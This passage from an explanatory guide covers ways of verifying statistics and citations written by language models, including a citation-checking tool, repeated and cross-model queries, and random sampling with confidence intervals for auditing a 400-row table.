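| Unverified | 99 | 3 |

The software's ratings matched the people's 94.4 per cent of the time, counting its last two categories as "not real". In the 148 ratings where people had judged a reference fake or doubtful, the software never certified it. Its true error rate on such references could still be a little above zero, because a checker that accepted 2 per cent of fakes would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 148 tries.

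In all 17 disagreements, the software had failed to confirm a real work, and the reference had at least one wrong detail, such as the year, the journal or a co-author. A reader should therefore look up a rejected reference by hand, because it may refer to a real work despite its errors.

Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he or she has a financial interest in the result. The comparison left out Smith's ratings, which reduces the problem, but a test by people with no connection to the company would be more convincing.

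The test also used mostly references to academic works. Smith and colleagues note that OpenAlex covers books and "grey literature", which includes official reports, less fully than Google Scholar does. The software may therefore miss more censuses and yearbooks than this test suggests.

SourceVerify checks only the details of the reference, not whether the work contains the claim. It could approve the 1841 census as the source for a population of 8.8 million even if the census gives a different figure.

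### Asking the model again

Another shortcut is to ask the model the same question several times. Its answers may vary if it hasn't learned the figure well, whereas it might repeat a figure that it has.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on the World Bank figures. They asked each question five times and measured how much the answers varied relative to their average. Then they calculated how closely this variation correlated with each country's error. A correlation of 1 would mean the countries with more variable answers also had proportionally larger errors, and 0 would mean there was no such relationship.

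| Statistic | Correlation between variation and error |
|---|---|
| Population | 0.75 |
| Access to electricity | 0.65 |
| Six other statistics | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| GDP | 0.25 |
| Maternal deaths | 0.16 |
| GDP per person employed | −0.02 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that variation accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in error between countries. Population did much better, but the questions were about recent populations and the models date from 2023, so the result may not apply to Ireland in 1845.

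Asking the model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error it has learned firmly. If its training data often paired 9,018,799 with the wrong year, it may give the same wrong answer five times. Widely varying answers are a good reason to check a figure first, but a figure still needs checking when the answers are identical.

Repeated questions may work better for references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested direct questions, such as whether a work exists, and indirect ones, such as who wrote it. Models often named different authors each time for an invented work, but often recalled a real work's authors correctly. A reader who repeats the indirect question can compare the names given, whereas the direct question can produce the same confident "yes" every time. In *GhostCite*, models asked to judge citations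 did worse than chance.

This method is harder to use with official statistics. A census has no list of authors for a model to reproduce, and "the census commissioners" would be a safe guess for any year, including 1845. A reader could ask for the page or the column headings instead, but a model may be unable to give those correctly even for a real census.

### Asking another model

Asking a second model avoids errors specific to the first, and *Verification & Citation* calls this one of the strongest ways to verify an answer. But the guide also warns that both models may draw on the same flawed source.

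Suppose one model gives 1,000 figures, of which 600 are right, and a second model repeats 540 of the right ones. If it also repeats 20 of the 400 wrong ones, a figure that both models give has a 96 per cent chance of being right (540/560). If it repeats 200 of the wrong ones, the chance is 73 per cent (540/740). Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share more errors, and a reader cannot know how many they share for old populations or harvests.

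Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because if they give different numbers for the same quantity, place, date and vintage, at least one is wrong. But the numbers may also differ because of a detail missing from both answers. For example, one model might give 8,175,124 for 1841 and the other 8,174,031, and both numbers are in official reports.

### Asking a model to search

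A model with web search can save the most time, because it can find documents the reader would not have thought of. In the test by Moayeri and colleagues, search cut one model's average error by almost half, but the remaining error was still large. The reader can reduce the risk further by asking the model to support each number with a link, the page, the exact sentence or table row with its headings, and the name of whoever made the estimate.

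The reader then has to open the link and find the quoted passage, since a model can also write a quotation from memory. Finding a quotation takes much less time than searching a whole report, and the surrounding text often supplies details that a table leaves out. For example, the sentence in which Boyle and Ó Gráda give the figure 8,525,000 begins with "We estimate", and the sentence before it dates the total to the end of 1845.

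## How many figures in a table to check

A model can write 400 rows in a few minutes, and few readers will check every row as closely as the one about Ireland. Most will check some of the rows and judge the whole table by the result. Inspectors and auditors have rules for this kind of sampling, and the same rules apply to a table of statistics.

### Choosing the rows

Readers often begin with rows they know something about, because those are quick to check. The model is also more likely to have got those rows right, so these checks make the table seem more accurate than it is.

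Suppose a table has 400 rows, of which 100 are about familiar countries and recent years. Two of the familiar rows are wrong, and so are 60 of the other 300, which makes the overall error rate 15.5 per cent. A reader who checks 40 of the familiar rows has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If the reader instead picks 40 rows at random from the whole table, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

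Tests of language models have a similar weakness, because they can only measure the knowledge that their designers think to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) calls this availability bias. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used exam with a fixed list of questions. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) sampled from about 100 million facts that the same model had written without such a list, and found that only about 75 per cent of the sample was true. MMLU is multiple choice and also tests reasoning, so the choice of questions probably explains only part of the gap.

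Readers can select rows at random by numbering them and using a spreadsheet's random-number function. They then need to check every selected row, because replacing a difficult row with an easier one biases the sample.

Professional standards differ on whether samples must be chosen with random numbers. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American regulator's standard for auditing samples of a company's accounts, accepts haphazard selection for some tests. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, warns that people who pick haphazardly can be biased without noticing. Random selection makes more sense for a table, since random numbers are easy to generate.

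Checking every tenth row, a common shortcut, can give a very unrepresentative sample. If a table lists the same ten countries in the same order for each of 40 years, every tenth row is about the same country. Picking a country at random and then one of its rows also skews the sample if some countries have many more rows than others, because each row of a country with few rows is more likely to be picked.

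Checking a sample of rows can't reveal what the table leaves out. Auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, which they can't find by checking the recorded ones. A reader who suspects that a table omits some countries has to compare it with a full list of countries.

### When every checked row is right

Let *p* be the share of wrong rows in a large table. A row picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random rows are all right is

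(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the rows are wrong, the chance of 29 clean checks is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 per cent. If more are wrong, the chance is smaller. So 29 clean checks rule out an error rate of 10 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence.

A small table needs slightly fewer checks, because each check leaves fewer unchecked rows that could contain errors. The last column comes from the IPPC standard's figures for a shipment of 400 units.

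| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed, very large table | Clean checks needed, 400 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 59 | 55 |
| 2% | 149 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 211 |

Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent in a table of 400 rows means checking more than half of it.

The highest error rate *p* that fits *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*. This is because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, and e⁻ⁿᵖ equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without serious complications. It works well even for 20 checks, where it gives 15 per cent and the exact answer is 14.

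In a large table, the chance of finding an error depends far more on the number of rows checked than on the percentage, although people often choose a fixed percentage. The IPPC standard shows this for inspectors who always open 2 per cent of a shipment. If one unit in ten is infested, they have a 57 per cent chance of finding the infestation when they open 8 units out of 400, and a 99.8 per cent chance when they open 60 out of 3,000.

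"95 per cent confidence" means that a table with too many errors would pass the check at most 5 per cent of the time, not that a table that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. Suppose that of 1,000 tables, 900 have errors in 10 per cent of their rows and 100 have none. After 29 checks on each, all 100 good tables pass, but so do about 42 of the bad ones. About 30 per cent of the tables that pass are bad.

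The formula also assumes that the checker notices every error. A checker may miss one, for example by accepting a matching number from a table that uses different territorial borders. If a checker overlooks one error in five, the number of clean checks needed to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent rises from 59 to 74.

### When a checked row is wrong

If a reader finds one mistake in 59 checks, the sample no longer rules out an error rate above 5 per cent, though it doesn't show that the table's rate is that high. To rule out such a rate while allowing for one mistake, a reader needs 93 checks.

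A few mistakes can matter less in a larger sample. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from a guide for auditors, gives the highest error rate consistent with each result. For 300 checks, that rate is 1.0 per cent with no errors, 1.6 per cent with one and 2.1 per cent with two.

Planning 59 checks and continuing to 93 if one fails gives a bad table two chances to pass. A table with 5 per cent of its rows wrong then passes about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. Drawing a new sample in the hope of a better result is worse, and the IPPC standard forbids it unless there is a technical reason, such as a mistake in drawing the first sample.

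A reader can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many figures to check and how many errors to allow. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends this method, called *acceptance sampling*, for data that people have labelled by hand. The checker inspects the chosen number of items, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. In the paper's analysis, this needed up to 50 per cent fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees.

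The number of errors allowed also affects whether good tables pass. A table with only 1 per cent of its rows wrong has a 55 per cent chance of passing 59 checks when no errors are allowed. With 93 checks and one error allowed, its chance rises to 76 per cent, while a table with 5 per cent of its rows wrong is about as likely to pass as before.

### A table of 400 rows

Many readers don't want to accept or reject a table but to know roughly how much of it is wrong. Suppose a model writes 400 rows of historical statistics, and a reader checks 40 of them at random:

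| Result | Rows | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 26 | 65% |
| Refuted | 6 | 15% |
| Undetermined | 8 | 20% |

The best single estimate from the refuted rows is that 15 per cent of the table is wrong, or 60 rows. Another random sample of 40 would probably give a slightly different share, so the reader should also report a range. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of an American government handbook on statistics, recommends a formula by Edwin Wilson for this:

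(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of rows checked, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p̂ = 0.15 and *n* = 40, this becomes

(0.198 ± 0.121) / 1.096

which gives a range from about 7 to 29 per cent, or roughly 28 to 116 rows of the table.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which fails when errors are rare. With one error in 40 checks, its lower limit is below zero. With no errors, it gives a range of 0 to 0 per cent, which wrongly implies that 40 clean checks prove the whole table is right. Klie and colleagues prefer an exact method to either formula. For 6 errors in 40, it gives about 6 to 30 per cent, so choosing between it and Wilson's formula makes little difference here.

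Correcting the six wrong rows barely improves the table. If the estimate is right, about 54 more remain among the 360 unchecked rows.

### Reporting the undetermined rows

The refuted share is a minimum for the sample, because some of the eight undetermined rows may also be wrong. If all eight are, 14 of the 40 sampled rows are wrong, or 35 per cent. Wilson's formula then gives a range of 22 to 50 per cent for the whole table, or about 89 to 202 rows.

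Reporting only the 15 per cent assumes that all eight undetermined rows are right, and reporting only the 35 per cent assumes that they are all wrong. Leaving them out gives 6 errors in 32, or 19 per cent, but this assumes that they are wrong about as often as the other rows. They may well be wrong more often, since obscure figures are harder for the reader to check and for the model to recall. The reader should therefore report that 15 per cent of the sample was wrong and that up to 35 per cent could be.

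Real checks of models' output also leave some items undecided. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, checked 100 claims from GPT-4.1 by hand and found 75 true and 14 false. They could not decide the other 11, mostly because parts of those claims made no sense, so between 14 and 25 per cent of the sample was false.

A table that doesn't define its figures can make correct rows look false, as well as leaving others undetermined. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had software judge 1,000 facts from a newer collection. The software rated 92.8 per cent true and 0.5 per cent false when it was given a description of each fact's subject, but 80 per cent true and 7.7 per cent false without the descriptions.

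The undetermined share also depends on how hard the checker looked. For a sample of subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web documents contained 55 per cent of the information in a set of 50, and 41 per cent of the information in a set of 200. A checker who spends five minutes on each row will leave more rows undetermined than one who spends an afternoon in a library, so the report should state how long the checker searched.

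Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who is missing documents for an amount decides whether to keep searching by first asking whether the conclusion would change if that amount were wrong. Someone who needs a table with less than 5 per cent of its rows wrong can already reject this one, because six of the 40 rows (15 per cent) are refuted. Someone who could tolerate 25 per cent should try to settle the eight undetermined rows, since they could push the sample over that limit.

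### Counting errors in the sources

A row can have the right figure but the wrong source, and a single error rate doesn't capture both. The reader of the 400-row table could also record whether each source contains the figure.

| Figure | Source contains it | Source doesn't contain it or doesn't exist | Source not found or not opened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 17 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
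| Refuted | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Undetermined | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 7 | 40 |

Although 65 per cent of the figures are confirmed, only half the rows have a verified source. At least 13 of the 40 sources (33 per cent) are bad, and up to 20 could be. Among the figures with a verified source, the refuted one might be a copied misprint, and the two undetermined ones could be assumptions, like Maddison's $400 for Australia.

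Auditors make a similar distinction. If nobody signed a payment slip, the company broke its own rules, but the payment may still be correct. *AS 2315* says that auditors who use one sample to test both compliance with the rules and the amounts should evaluate the two separately. Which rate matters more for a table depends on its use. Someone drawing a rough chart may care mainly about the figures, while a historian publishing the table with its references needs both to be right.

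### Dividing the table into groups

An average of 15 per cent can combine an accurate half of a table with an inaccurate half. In earlier experiments, models made larger errors for early decades and poor countries, so a reader might check early and late dates separately, or poorly and well documented countries. Separating common sources from obscure ones is also useful.

Suppose 250 of the 400 rows are about the years since 1950 and 150 are about earlier years. The 40 checks might divide like this:

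| Period | Rows in table | Checked | Confirmed | Refuted | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1950 | 250 | 25 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Before 1950 | 150 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In the sample, 4 per cent of the rows from the later period are wrong, or 8 per cent if the undetermined row is wrong too. For the earlier period, the share is between 33 and 80 per cent. If errors were equally common in both periods, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that five or more of the six refuted rows came from the earlier period. The reader has good reason to set the early rows aside until someone checks them all.

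The later rows look much better, but 25 checks are not many. Even if the undetermined row is right, the error rate for this period could be as high as about 20 per cent by Wilson's formula.

The reader should choose the groups before looking at the results, because almost any sample contains some group that looks bad by chance. The reader should also choose only a few, because dividing the table by date, country and source at once makes eight groups, with about five checks in each. Finding no errors in five checks can't rule out an error rate of 40 per cent.

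It often makes sense to check more rows in the group that seems riskier. The reader then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a new sample has 20 rows from each period, with one wrong in the later period and seven in the earlier. The plain share is 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent, but the estimate for the table is

(250 × 1/20 + 150 × 7/20) / 400 ≈ 16%

A guess about where the errors are can be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of false facts ranged from 17.5 per cent for locations to 27.3 per cent for politics but did not rise as the model moved on to more obscure subjects. A wrong guess leaves the weighted estimate sound, but the reader will have made extra checks in the wrong place.

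### Rows that share a source

Opening a yearbook takes much longer than reading a second number in it, so a reader can save time by picking sources at random and checking several rows from each. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a version of this method in which a source with twice as many rows is twice as likely to be picked. The reader then checks at most a fixed number of rows from each source and averages the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the whole table's accuracy.

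Rows from the same source often share the same mistake. If a model copied a whole column for the wrong year, every row from that column is wrong. In the extreme case, the rows from each source are either all right or all wrong. Then 40 clean rows from ten sources count as only ten independent checks, which rule out an error rate above 26 per cent, whereas 40 independent clean rows would rule out a rate above about 7 per cent.

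### Rows that need their own check

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't verify any row outside it. If 55 rows in a 400-row table are checked and all are correct, as many as 19 of the other 345 could still be wrong without contradicting that result. Someone who quotes one of those unchecked rows is relying on an attributed source.

The writer should therefore check every row that a conclusion depends on, even if the sample checked out well. If an essay argues that a country's wheat harvest doubled between 1850 and 1900, the writer should check the figures for both years. If an argument depends on ten rows and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent.

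A row that makes up a large share of a total, such as China's in a table of world population, is worth checking. The highest and lowest values are also worth checking, because a misplaced decimal point can easily put a row at the top or bottom of a table.

Auditors examine the most important items individually and sample from the rest, and a reader can do the same. If 12 of the 400 rows matter most, the reader checks all 12 and draws the random sample from the other 388. Mixing the two sets of results would distort the estimated error rate, because the reader didn't choose those 12 rows at random.
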